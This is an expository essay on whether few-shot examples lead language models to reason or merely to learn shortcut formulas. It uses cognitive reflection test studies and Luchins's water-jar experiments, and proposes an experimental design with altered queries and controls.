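# In-context learning as shortcut learning: whether few-shot examples teach a language model to reason or only a pattern that fits

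## Few-shot examples, shortcuts and what is meant by reasoning

In-context learning is when a language model adapts to a task using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A language model is a neural network that continues a prompt by repeatedly adding a likely next word or piece of a word. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine how it does this. Developers set them by training the network on very large amounts of text. Teaching a trained network a new task used to require fine-tuning, which means adjusting the weights again on thousands more examples. With in-context learning, a user instead writes a few solved problems into the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, which the network often solves.

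It is less obvious what the model has taken from the solved problems. They usually fit the intended method, but they may also fit a simpler formula or a cue that happens to go with the right answers. A correct answer to the next problem may come from any of these.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, brought the term "in-context learning" into general use. Brown and colleagues typically gave the model 10 to 100 solved examples and did not update its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one solved example and 71.2% with several.

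### A short prompt

The prompt below shortens three word problems from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

> Roger has 5 tennis balls. He buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many balls does he have now? 11.
>
> A server room held 9 computers, and technicians added 5 more on each of 4 days. How many computers are there now? 29.
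>
> A cafeteria had 23 apples. The cooks used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many apples are there now?

The first two problems, with their answers, are the examples (many papers say "demonstrations" or "exemplars"), and the third is the query. Using a prompt with some solved examples is called few-shot prompting, and using one with only the query and perhaps an instruction is called zero-shot prompting. The prompt above doesn't state that the task is arithmetic or that the answer should be a bare number, so the examples have to convey both.

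Wei and colleagues added the intermediate steps between each question and its answer in such prompts: Roger starts with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes its own steps for the query before it answers. Such written steps are called a chain of thought. In the paper's opening illustration, where the tennis-ball problem is the only example, the model gets the apples problem wrong without the steps (27) and right with them (9). On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, eight examples with written steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tested. A model can also produce a chain of thought without examples if the prompt asks it to think step by step. Developers have since trained language models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. These are called reasoning models.

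In both examples, the answer is the first number plus the product of the other two (5 + 2 × 3 and 9 + 5 × 4). A system that applied this formula and ignored the stories would get both examples right, but on the apple problem it would answer 23 + 20 × 6 = 143. The intended rule, meaning the method the examples are meant to convey, is to follow what happens to the quantity in the story, which gives 23 − 20 + 6 = 9. The formula is a shortcut, a simpler rule that gives the right answer on the examples but not on every problem the intended rule covers.

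This is a fact about the examples, not evidence about any model. The wrong answer in the published illustration, 27, matches neither rule, so this formula does not explain it. But the examples do show that two solved problems can fit more than one rule. The same can happen with solved versions of the bat-and-ball problem, a short puzzle with a tempting wrong answer.

### Shortcut learning in trained networks

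The idea of a shortcut is older than few-shot prompting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about networks that learn through changes to their weights. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended solution still works. A rule that fits the training data but fails on new data from the same source is a case of ordinary overfitting.

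In one toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned location. When the experimenters broke the link between object and corner, it did no better than guessing. The people who made the training pictures meant shape to be the rule, but nothing in the pictures makes shape a better rule than location.

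A medical case shows how well a shortcut can score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, while only 1.2% of those from the NIH were, so a rule that used the hospital and ignored the lungs would do rather well. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

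The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. When tested on one system at a time, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. Another network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital system, was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites.

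They could not rule out every other difference between the sites, but they also resampled the data so that the training sets differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital system. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the systems it had trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score on the training systems rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. That result is hard to explain without the shortcut.

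Such cases lead Geirhos and colleagues to adapt a rule from animal psychology against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance well enough. They add that networks may still acquire such abilities, but a score on a dataset is poor evidence that they have.

### When the shortcut comes from the prompt

Brown and colleagues hoped that few-shot prompting would reduce this kind of problem. Among its advantages over fine-tuning, they listed a smaller risk that the model learns the peculiarities of a large but narrow dataset.

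The prompt can also have peculiarities of its own. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted some in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, which they describe as the first study of shortcut learning without training. The task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added a cue, such as the word "movie", to the end of the examples with one of the two labels, then added the same cue to test reviews that deserved the other label. On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of GPT2-large fell from 63.46% to 22.01%. If the cue had merely confused the model, its accuracy should have been near the 50% or so expected from guessing. A score this far below that means the model mostly gave the label that had been paired with the cue.

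That experiment used small models that are now very old, so it shows only that a network can pick up a shortcut with its weights fixed. The problem seems to persist in newer models. *From Harm to Help* reports that reasoning models (2025) may copy the steps and even the conclusion of an example whose wording resembles the query's.

Because the weights are fixed, a shortcut from the prompt disappears when the examples are removed, whereas a shortcut from training stays in the network and can affect every later input. An experimenter can therefore give the same model the same query with different examples or with none, and trace a difference in the answers to the examples. To get a comparable contrast for the X-rays, Zech and colleagues had to assemble new sets of patients and train new networks.

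The amount of evidence differs too. The rule that went by hospital made mistakes on the X-ray training data, because 1,353 of the NIH X-rays were labeled as pneumonia and most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were not. The formula for the tennis balls and the computers makes no mistakes on its two examples. With so few examples, a rule can fit perfectly and still be quite wrong in general.

When two rules both fit the training data, which one a model learns depends partly on the procedure that adjusts its weights, which tends towards simple functions. No such procedure runs while the model processes a prompt, so its response to the examples depends on tendencies left by its earlier training, some of which are already shortcuts. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model brings to any prompt, such as a preference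 for common words as labels, from "acquired" shortcuts, which it takes from the examples. Song, Li and colleagues suspect that the first kind makes the second easier to pick up. A wrong answer after a set of examples is therefore not enough to show that the examples caused it, because the model might have given the same answer without them.

### Two questions and a working definition

The debate about few-shot examples and reasoning conflates two questions. The first is whether the examples changed which rule the model applies. An experimenter can answer this by comparing the model's outputs with and without the examples, on queries where the candidate rules would give different answers. The second is whether applying that rule counts as reasoning. More queries alone will not settle this, because the answer also depends on what "reasoning" means.

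Whether few-shot examples change a model's rule is a separate question from whether the model reasons. Suppose the tennis ball and computer examples did lead a model to the formula, and so changed its rule. Whether it reasoned depends on the kind of reasoning meant. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguish deductive reasoning, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are, from inductive reasoning, which goes from observations to a conclusion that is only likely. Extracting a formula from two cases looks like reasonable induction. Applying it to the apples problem is a failure of deduction, because the formula has no place for the 20 apples the cooks used. If a model instead solves the apples problem just as well without examples, the examples changed nothing, and whether the model reasons remains an open question.

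Wei and colleagues acknowledged, in a passage that Huang and Chang quote, that the written steps in a chain of thought resemble the way people think through a problem, but that this leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning.

Testing for reasoning requires a narrower definition than the everyday one. A working definition is deriving the answer from the conditions stated in the query, so that the answer changes correctly when a relevant condition changes. If the cooks use 15 apples instead of 20, the answer should change from 9 to 14, but replacing the apples with pears should leave it at 9. Recent work on testing models uses similar criteria. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) starts from Newell and Simon's definition of reasoning as manipulating symbols to get from premises to conclusions, and adds that reasoning should withstand changes in surface wording. *Better Think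 Thrice* (2026) separates two things a model must do when a premise changes: recognize that the situation has changed, and work out what follows.

Changing a number is a weak test of this, because a fixed formula such as 23 − 20 + 6 still works when 15 replaces 20. A stronger test changes the problem so that the old method fails. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained annotators make small edits of this kind to hard competition problems. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table to give a presentation are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in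 the middle, which happens in only 2 of the 6 possible orders of a consecutive group, so the answer drops to 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got the altered problem right in half of 20 attempts. In about 30% of the failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and used the old method. The prompt contained no examples, so the old method must have come from training. Huang and colleagues found that adding the original problem and its solution as an example could make performance worse, since models sometimes missed the difference between the two problems. Sonnet's results show that a model can meet the definition of reasoning on one attempt and miss it on the next, and that most of its failures may have nothing to do with a shortcut.

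This working definition applies only to a model's answers and does not cover what goes on inside the network. Some dispute it, and Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that such tests measure only how stable a model's outputs are.

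## Formulas that fit the examples in the cognitive reflection test

The bat-and-ball problem is one of three short problems in the cognitive reflection test (CRT), which Frederick published in 2005. Each has a tempting wrong answer. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In the second, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5 minutes. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is how long it takes to cover half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the right answer is 47 days.

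Anyone can write more problems of each type by changing the objects and the numbers. The new problems share a structure and usually a formula, as the tennis-ball and computer problems did.

### Ten models and 455 people

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and 455 people. The three original problems were probably in the models' training data, so the study used 50 new versions of each. A program generated the bat-and-ball and machine problems, while assistants hired for the study, who did not know the hypothesis, wrote the lily-pad ones. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, "intuitive" (the tempting mistake) and "atypical" (any other mistake).

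People solved 38% of the problems and gave the tempting wrong answer to 55%. The smallest models mostly failed to understand the problems; GPT-1, for example, answered one with "a lot". GPT-3-davinci-003, the most able model before ChatGPT, understood them well enough to give the tempting answer to 80%, but it got only 5% right. ChatGPT-3.5 got 59% right, and GPT-4 got 96%.

No model was given solved examples in these runs, and GPT-4 had still nearly mastered the problems by 2023, so the study is outdated as a measure of what models can do. It is still useful for what it shows about examples, because GPT-3-davinci-003 did so badly without them.

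A second experiment varied the steps the models wrote out. When GPT-3-davinci-003 was instructed to use algebra, its share of correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, although it also made more mistakes of other kinds. GPT-4 still got 88% right when instructed to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation.

### One formula for each type

In the third experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues added between 0 and 49 of the other problems of the same type, with their correct solutions, as examples before each problem. They recorded how often GPT-3-davinci-003 then solved that problem correctly.

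| Problem type | Correct with no examples | Correct with examples | Formula that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and widgets | 2% | 92% after two | the stated duration |
| Lily pads | 12% | 92% after seven | total time minus one |
| Bat and ball | 0% | 78% after thirty | (total minus difference) divided by two |

The examples changed the model's answers, and the formulas could explain how. Hagendorff and colleagues give all three formulas themselves. They say the quick gain on the machine problems was to be expected, because the model can solve them just by repeating the duration.

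In one of their machine problems, 7 people need 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the solver must find how long 4 people need for 4 jackets. Each person makes one jacket in 7 hours, so 4 people working side by side finish 4 jackets in 7 hours. The answer is the duration given in the problem whenever the number of workers and the number of products change in proportion. A solver can therefore get it right by reasoning about how long each tailor takes or by copying the number in front of "hours".

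In the lily pad problem, the patch doubles in size every day and fills the lake on day T. It covered half the lake the day before, so the answer is T − 1. The same formula works for problems about mold on bread or bats in a cave, provided that the quantity doubles once per unit of time and the question asks when it reached half its final amount.

The bat-and-ball formula takes slightly more work. Let x be the price of the cheaper item, D the difference and T the total. The other item costs x + D, so:

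x + (x + D) = T

2x = T − D

x = (T − D) / 2

With T = 1.10 and D = 1.00, this gives 0.05. The tempting answer comes from the simpler equation x + D = T, which counts the cheaper item only once and gives T − D, twice the right price.

A solver can also find this formula without algebra, by searching for arithmetic that fits the examples. Suppose one example has a total of $13, a difference of $10 and the answer $1.50, and another has a total of $54, a difference of $50 and the answer $2. Subtracting the difference from the total gives 3 and 4, and halving those gives the answers. The solver doesn't need to know what "more than" means, or even that the numbers are prices. On every problem of this type, it gives the same answer as a solver that uses algebra.

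Algebra and the old formula give different answers only when the problem needs a different equation. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* includes an item in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. Someone using algebra writes 2x + (2x + 2) = 2.60 and finds that one ball costs $0.15, whereas the old formula gives $0.30.

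### Even simpler rules

The examples are underdetermined, meaning that other rules fit them as well as the formulas in the table do. The preprint of the study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), prints all the problems. In each of the 50 machine problems, the duration is also the larger of the two numbers, the one that occurs most often and the last one in the text. In the tailoring problem, that number is 7. The original problem about widgets would rule out some of these other rules, because its larger and last number is 100, the tempting wrong answer.

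Some models did use at least one of these rules. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models got 15% of the CRT problems right with no examples, and all but one of their correct answers were on the machine problems. Hagendorff and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to repeat the most frequent number in the prompt, which the models also did when that number was the wrong answer.

The bat-and-ball problems have a different weakness. The difference in price is always 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 or 500, and the total begins with the same digit as the difference. A solver could therefore ignore the difference, drop the first digit of the total and halve the rest. For a total of 54, this gives 4 and then 2. The 50 problems also contain only 20 combinations of total and difference, and 44 of the problems share both numbers with at least one other. For example, seven different pairs of objects cost $54 together and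 differ by $50.

A solved example with the same numbers already contains the answer to the query. If the thirty examples were drawn at random from the other 49 problems, about 73% of the queries would have had such an example in the prompt. The model scored 78%, so copying could in principle account for most of its score, though the closeness of the two figures doesn't show that it copied.

There is fairly good evidence that copying is not the whole explanation. Hagendorff and Fabi ran a similar experiment on different problems in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, a June 2023 preprint. The prices in its bat-and-ball problems vary much more, such as a total of $200 with a difference of $40, and only two of the 50 problems share both numbers. Dropping the first digit of the total would not work on most of them. GPT-3-davinci-003 still improved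 significantly on all three types of problem after 45 examples. So it could probably extract something more general than an answer to copy, though the formula (T − D) / 2 fits these problems too. Hagendorff and Fabi concede that such similar problems "might allow the exploitation for simple heuristics".

Subtracting one gives the wrong answer to two of their lily-pad problems. In one, the depth of snow doubles every 2 hours and reaches a meter after 20 hours, so it reached half a meter after 18 hours, not 19. In the other, the temperature of a fire doubles every 5 minutes. The preprint doesn't report separate results for these two, and two problems out of fifty would be too few to show much.

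The number of examples GPT-3-davinci-003 needed for each type of problem also fits the idea that it was learning formulas. It needed two for the machine problems, where the answer only had to be copied, seven for the lily-pad problems, where it had to subtract one, and thirty for the bat-and-ball problems, where it had to subtract and halve. The order of difficulty was reversed for ChatGPT-3.5, which usually wrote out its steps. Without examples, it got all of the bat-and-ball problems right, but only 56% of the lily-pad problems and 24% of the machine problems. If the examples had taught GPT-3-davinci-003 to work the problems through, one might expect it to have needed more than two for the machine problems. This evidence is weak, because ChatGPT did much better on the machine problems in the June set, getting 78% right.

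### Improved intuition

Hagendorff and colleagues interpret the gains as better "intuition". They borrow psychology's distinction between system 1, which is fast and automatic, and system 2, which is slow and deliberate. A language model produces each word in a single pass through its network, so they think it can deliberate only by writing steps down and reading them back, and a short answer without steps must come from something like system 1. People who have seen many similar problems may learn to answer them correctly at once, and Hagendorff and colleagues think the examples had a similar effect on GPT-3-davinci-003. They say they are not equating the model's processes with human ones.

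They extend this to the newer models. GPT-4 could answer most of the problems without writing steps, and they think this is likely because the ChatGPT models' training included enough CRT-like problems. They also say that some models may have solved the more schematic problems from memory.

This reading is compatible with a shortcut. An answer is intuitive if it comes quickly and without written steps, whichever rule produces it. A person who has practiced the algebra until it is automatic has an intuition about bats and balls, and so does a person who has memorized "subtract and halve". Hagendorff and colleagues did not need to distinguish between these two to show that the examples improved the model's short answers.

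A study of people shows what it would take to tell them apart. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested 147 French speakers on bat-and-ball problems and two other kinds of reasoning problem. In the middle of each task, the training group solved three problems and read an explanation after each. In one problem, a banana and an apple cost $1.40 together and the banana costs $1.00 more than the apple. The explanation showed that if the apple cost 40 cents, the banana would cost $1.40 and the total would be $1.80. After the training, most participants gave correct answers immediately, even under time pressure and while memorizing a pattern of dots.

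Franiatte and colleagues mixed these problems with versions that left out the words "more than". In one, a park holds 140 adults and children, and 100 of them are adults, so there are 40 children. Someone who had learned only to subtract and halve would answer 20, which was one of the four options. The researchers included these versions to detect guessing and inattention, but they would also reveal whether a participant was applying the formula blindly. The GPT-3 experiment did not include any problems of this kind after its examples.

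### Questions with a false assumption

Because CRT problems of the same type are so alike, Hagendorff and colleagues repeated their experiments with 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a hidden false assumption. A well-known example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People tend to answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. Another asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers asked it separately where the church was, and counted the mistake as intuitive only if it answered correctly.

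With no examples, GPT-3-davinci-003 noticed the false assumption in 18% of the questions and gave the tempting answer to 72%. With ten or more solved illusions in the prompt, it got over 64% right. No arithmetic formula could have helped, and an answer about Noah doesn't help with a question about a church. The model had to find the false detail in each new question using facts that the examples did not contain. The June preprint also makes this argument, and calls the improvement especially impressive because the illusions differ too much for the model to learn a specific rule.

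That is a good reason to think that examples can do more than supply a formula. But every illusion contains a false assumption, so ten solved illusions may teach a model to expect a mistake in the question and look for it. A plain instruction had nearly the same effect. When the researchers gave the model no examples but added a sentence telling it to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, its score rose from 18% to 54%. Much of what the model learned from the examples may therefore have been the same advice.

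Ordinary questions would have helped to test this. A model that has learned to check assumptions should still answer normally when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but one that has learned to object might find fault with that question too. Hagendorff and colleagues don't report giving a model ordinary questions after the solved illusions.

The check also doesn't settle how to interpret the CRT results. A model may use a formula when the examples share one and do something else when they don't, so success on the illusions is not evidence that GPT-3-davinci-003 understood the bat-and-ball problem.

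### Removing the trap

Hagendorff and Fabi also tried the CRT problems without the wording that makes them deceptive, this time with no examples. In the changed bat-and-ball problems, the more expensive item simply has a price, so if it costs $40 out of a total of $200, the other costs $160. In the machine problems, the number of workers stays the same: if 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, the same 2 cleaners need 5 hours for 5 rooms. In the lily-pad problems, they deleted the statement that the patch doubles, and counted half the total time as correct. (That assumes steady growth, which the changed problem does not state.)

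GPT-3-davinci-003 got 100% of the reworded bat-and-ball problems right, 86% of the machine problems and 98% of the lily-pad problems, compared with 0%, 12% and 4% with the original wording. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that the deceptive phrases lead the model, like people, to replace the problem with an easier one. The higher scores make it unlikely that weak arithmetic caused the original errors.

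However, the right answer to each changed problem is the tempting wrong answer to the original. The model had already given that answer to all of the original bat-and-ball problems, 66% of the machine problems and 94% of the lily-pad problems. A model that ignored the words "more than" would score 0% on the original bat-and-ball problems and 100% on the changed ones, as this model did. The high scores are therefore not evidence that the model followed the new wording. On the bat-and-ball problems, it failed the working definition of reasoning given earlier, because its answer stayed the same when a relevant condition changed.

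The formulas fail on these changed problems too. For the $200 pair, subtracting and halving gives $80 instead of $160. For the cleaners, repeating the duration gives 2 hours instead of 5. For moss that covers a rock in 264 days, subtracting one gives 263 days instead of 132. The researchers could have tested whether GPT-3-davinci-003 was applying a formula or reading the query by putting the same problems after a set of solved ordinary ones.

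Neither the published article nor the two preprints report such a run, and the article's supplement lists models, tasks and instructions but no further experiments. Some later studies come close:

- Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, gave altered versions of the Hagendorff problems to newer models, but without solved examples.
- *Illusions of reflection* (2025) did vary whether the prompt contained example problems, but it asked the models to write or find new CRT problems, not to solve them.
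- *LogProber* (2024) reprints new CRT problems that Yax and colleagues wrote so that models could not have met them in training. In one, a scarf and a hat cost €220 together and the scarf costs €210 more. These guard against memorized answers, but subtracting and halving still gives the right price for the hat, €5.

None of these studies tested a model on altered problems after showing it solved examples, though other studies may have. Repeating the 2023 experiment unchanged on a current model would not replace that test, since GPT-4 already had almost no room to improve. Altered problems would still be informative, because examples that teach only a formula should make a capable model do worse on them.

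## How to build a query on which the shortcut fails

Abraham Luchins tested people this way in experiments published in 1942. They practiced one formula on a series of puzzles and then met a puzzle that the formula did not fit. Each puzzle gives the capacities of three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and asks how to measure out a target amount of water. The practiced formula was B − A − 2C. For example, with jars of 21, 127 and 3 quarts and a target of 100, the solver can fill B and pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 quarts.

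### Luchins's water jars

The series began with five practice problems that this formula solves. Next came two "critical" problems, which can also be solved in a simpler way, and then an "extinction" problem, which the simpler way solves but the formula doesn't. Two more critical problems followed. People had two and a half minutes for each problem. *Einstellungs-Effekte* (Luchins and Luchins, 1996) reprints the series, part of which is below.

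| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First practice problem | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| First critical problem | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
| Extinction problem | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C = 25 |
| Last critical problem | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C = 6 |

They also give the 1942 results for 79 students at Brooklyn College, all of whom had used the formula on the last two practice problems. The figures therefore describe people who had already picked up the formula, not everyone who practiced. On the first two critical problems, 82% of answers used the formula. On the extinction problem, 56% of students failed. On the last two critical problems, 64% of answers used the formula.

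The formula is the shortcut, even though it takes more steps than A − C, because it lets someone solve every practice problem without thinking about the water. It doesn't work on every problem with three jars.

Only the extinction problem can show that the formula leads people to a wrong answer. On a critical problem, a student who uses the formula still gets the right amount of water. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that such a student loses almost no time, because the long method takes only a few seconds once it is familiar and looking for a shorter one might take longer. It may therefore be sensible for the student to keep using the formula.

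A small change to the numbers removes this excuse. B − A − 2C equals A − C only if B = 2A + C, so in the last critical problem B must be 2 × 14 + 8 = 36. With any other B, A − C still gives 6 quarts, but B − A − 2C doesn't. *Mind the Trap*, a later study with water jars, includes this problem with 39 in place of 36, and the longer formula then gives 9. The two versions look almost the same, so a solver who gets the first right and uses the longer formula on the second has probably not checked whether it still works.

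The extinction problem might be hard even without practice, so the Brooklyn figures alone don't show that practice caused the failures. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems, followed by the same critical and extinction problems.

| Practice problems | Solved the extinction problem | Simpler method on both critical problems before it | Simpler method on both critical problems after it |
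|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 89% | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 75% | 12% | 38% |
| 40 | 43% | 7% | 29% |

Nearly everyone solved the extinction problem without practice, so it is not hard in itself, but fewer than half solved it after 40 practice problems. The groups were small, averaging fewer than 14 people, so the individual percentages are rough.

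A single practice problem was enough to stop most students from using the simpler method on the critical problems. But everyone who had done five or ten practice problems still solved the extinction problem, which suggests that they could drop the formula once it stopped working. An experimenter who used only critical problems would have greatly overestimated how fixed these students were on the formula.

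After five practice problems, many participants failed in 1942 and none did in 2009. Luchins and Luchins also found weaker effects in their later students. The possible reasons they list include less drill in schools and some students having read about the jars. The second reason applies even more to language models, whose training data probably contain the famous puzzles and their answers.

### Altered bat-and-ball, lily-pad and machine problems

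The same method works for the cognitive reflection test. Suppose a prompt contains several solved problems of one type, and the same formula solves them all. The experimenter then changes a condition in the query so that the formula no longer applies.

| Altered query | Right answer | Shortcut answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two items cost $200 together, and one of them costs $40. What does the other cost? | 200 − 40 = $160 | (200 − 40) / 2 = $80 |
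| A patch of lily pads doubles every day and fills a lake in 48 days. When did it cover a quarter of the lake? | 48 − 2 = day 46 | 48 − 1 = day 47 |
| Five machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. How long do they need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |

The first query uses the numbers from Hagendorff and Fabi's reworded problem, in which $40 is a price and not the difference between two prices. In the lily pad query, the pads cover half the lake on day 47 and a quarter of it on day 46. In the widget query, five machines together make one widget a minute, and the number of machines stays at five when there are more widgets to make.

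These queries separate the formula from the intended rule, but they don't rule out every other explanation for a model's answer. A model that always subtracts and never halves would still get the $160 right. For the machines, 100 is the right answer, but it is also the largest and last number in the query. A model might also give 47 days and 5 minutes from memory, whatever examples it had seen, because they are the well-known answers to the original puzzles.

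It is safer to work out the answer under every simple rule one can think of, then choose numbers that keep those answers apart:

| Revised query | Right answer | Shortcut answer | Answers from other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jacket and a scarf cost $190 together. The jacket costs $40 more than two of the scarves. How much is a scarf? | $50 | $75 | $150 (only subtract) |
| Algae double every day and cover a pond in 30 days. When did they cover a quarter of it? | day 28 | day 29 | day 7.5 (divide by four); day 47 (from memory) |
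| Four machines take 6 minutes to make 4 widgets. How long do they take to make 20? | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 (most frequent number); 20 (largest and last number) |

The price of a scarf comes from x + (2x + 40) = 190, so 3x = 150 and x = 50. This is harder than subtracting 40 from 200, so a model may now fail because it can't set up the equation. An altered query that rules out more shortcuts is often harder too, and the experiment has to allow for that.

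### Four conditions and two measures

To find out whether the examples caused a wrong answer, the experimenter needs to give the model both ordinary and altered queries, each with and without the examples:

- **Ordinary queries without examples** measure what the model can already do.
- **Ordinary queries with examples** show whether the examples help on the kind of problem they illustrate.
- **Altered queries without examples** measure how hard the alteration is, and how often the model gives the shortcut answer anyway.
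- **Altered queries with examples** are the only condition in which a shortcut taken from the examples would produce errors.

The altered queries give two measures. The *fall in accuracy* is accuracy without examples minus accuracy with them. The *rise in shortcut answers* is the share of answers that match the shortcut when the prompt includes examples, minus the share that match it when the prompt has none.

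The numbers below are invented. Two models, P and Q, each answer 100 altered queries, and without examples they do equally well.

| Invented results on 100 altered queries | Right | Shortcut answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q without examples | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| P with examples | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| Q with examples | 50 | 6 | 44 |

For both models, accuracy falls by 80 − 50 = 30 points. Shortcut answers rise by 38 − 4 = 34 points for P, but only by 6 − 4 = 2 points for Q. P seems to have learned the formula from the examples. The examples hurt Q's accuracy just as much, but its mistakes are scattered, so they must have another cause, perhaps the longer prompt. An experimenter who reported only accuracy could not tell the two models apart.

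P's shortcut answers rose by more than its right answers fell because its other mistakes went from 16 to 12. The shortcut answer probably replaced a different wrong answer on at least four queries. A weak model might show only this pattern, giving many more shortcut answers but no fewer right ones, because it couldn't solve the altered queries to begin with. The examples would have changed only which mistakes it made. It therefore helps to compare the answers query by query and count how many went from right to the shortcut answer.

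The test also needs ordinary queries. If the examples have no effect on a model's score on altered queries, the model may have learned the intended rule, or it may have ignored the examples. If its score on ordinary queries rose from 70 to 95, it can't have ignored them. This check doesn't work when a model already solves nearly all the ordinary problems, as GPT-4 did with the CRT in 2023. If the examples lowered such a model's score on altered queries, the result would still be informative, but if they didn't lower it, the result would be hard to interpret.

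The experimenter should write down the answer the shortcut would give before running the model. When a query contains three or four numbers, some combination of them will match almost any wrong answer, so it is easy to find a "shortcut" afterwards.

The number of queries matters too. If about half of 100 independent answers are right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way. CRT problems with different objects but the same numbers are hardly independent, so a hundred of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent problems.

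### Controls

**The model must be able to solve the altered query without examples.** Otherwise, the experimenter may blame the examples for a failure that would have happened without them. In Crooks and McNeil's study, the students who had no practice provided this check.

This control matters most when the query itself contains a trap. In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) tested models on a puzzle from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, which look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street and Darlinghurst in a group of gay villages. Alavi Naeini and colleagues connect such traps with Luchins's work, but here the false lead is in the query, so it is present even when the prompt contains no solved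 puzzles. GPT-4 did much worse than expert human players, and adding up to ten solved puzzles did not help. This result is about misleading queries and doesn't show that examples taught the model a wrong rule.

An experimenter who applies the control by keeping only the altered queries that the model solved without examples should then measure its accuracy without examples on a new set of attempts. Otherwise, accuracy can appear to fall when examples are added, even if they have no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each query on any attempt, whatever is in the prompt. If the experimenter keeps the queries it solved the first time, its accuracy on them starts at 100% and drops to about 50% on the next attempt. Such a success rate is plausible, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered seating problem described earlier in half of its attempts.

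**Some sets of examples should include counterexamples to the shortcut.** If all ten examples fit the formula, they give the model no reason to prefer another rule, so its use of the formula doesn't show that it can only extract formulas from examples. In a further condition, two of the ten examples can be problems on which the formula fails, with their correct solutions. If the shortcut answers mostly disappear, the original examples were the problem. If they persist, the model is applying a rule that its own examples contradict, which is a more serious failing.

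The examples that break the shortcut should alter the problem in a different way than the query does. If one of them gives a total of $90 and a single price of $30, and the query gives a total of $200 and a single price of $40, the model can copy the subtraction and would then have two formulas instead of one. A scarf-and-jacket query would be a better test after such an example.

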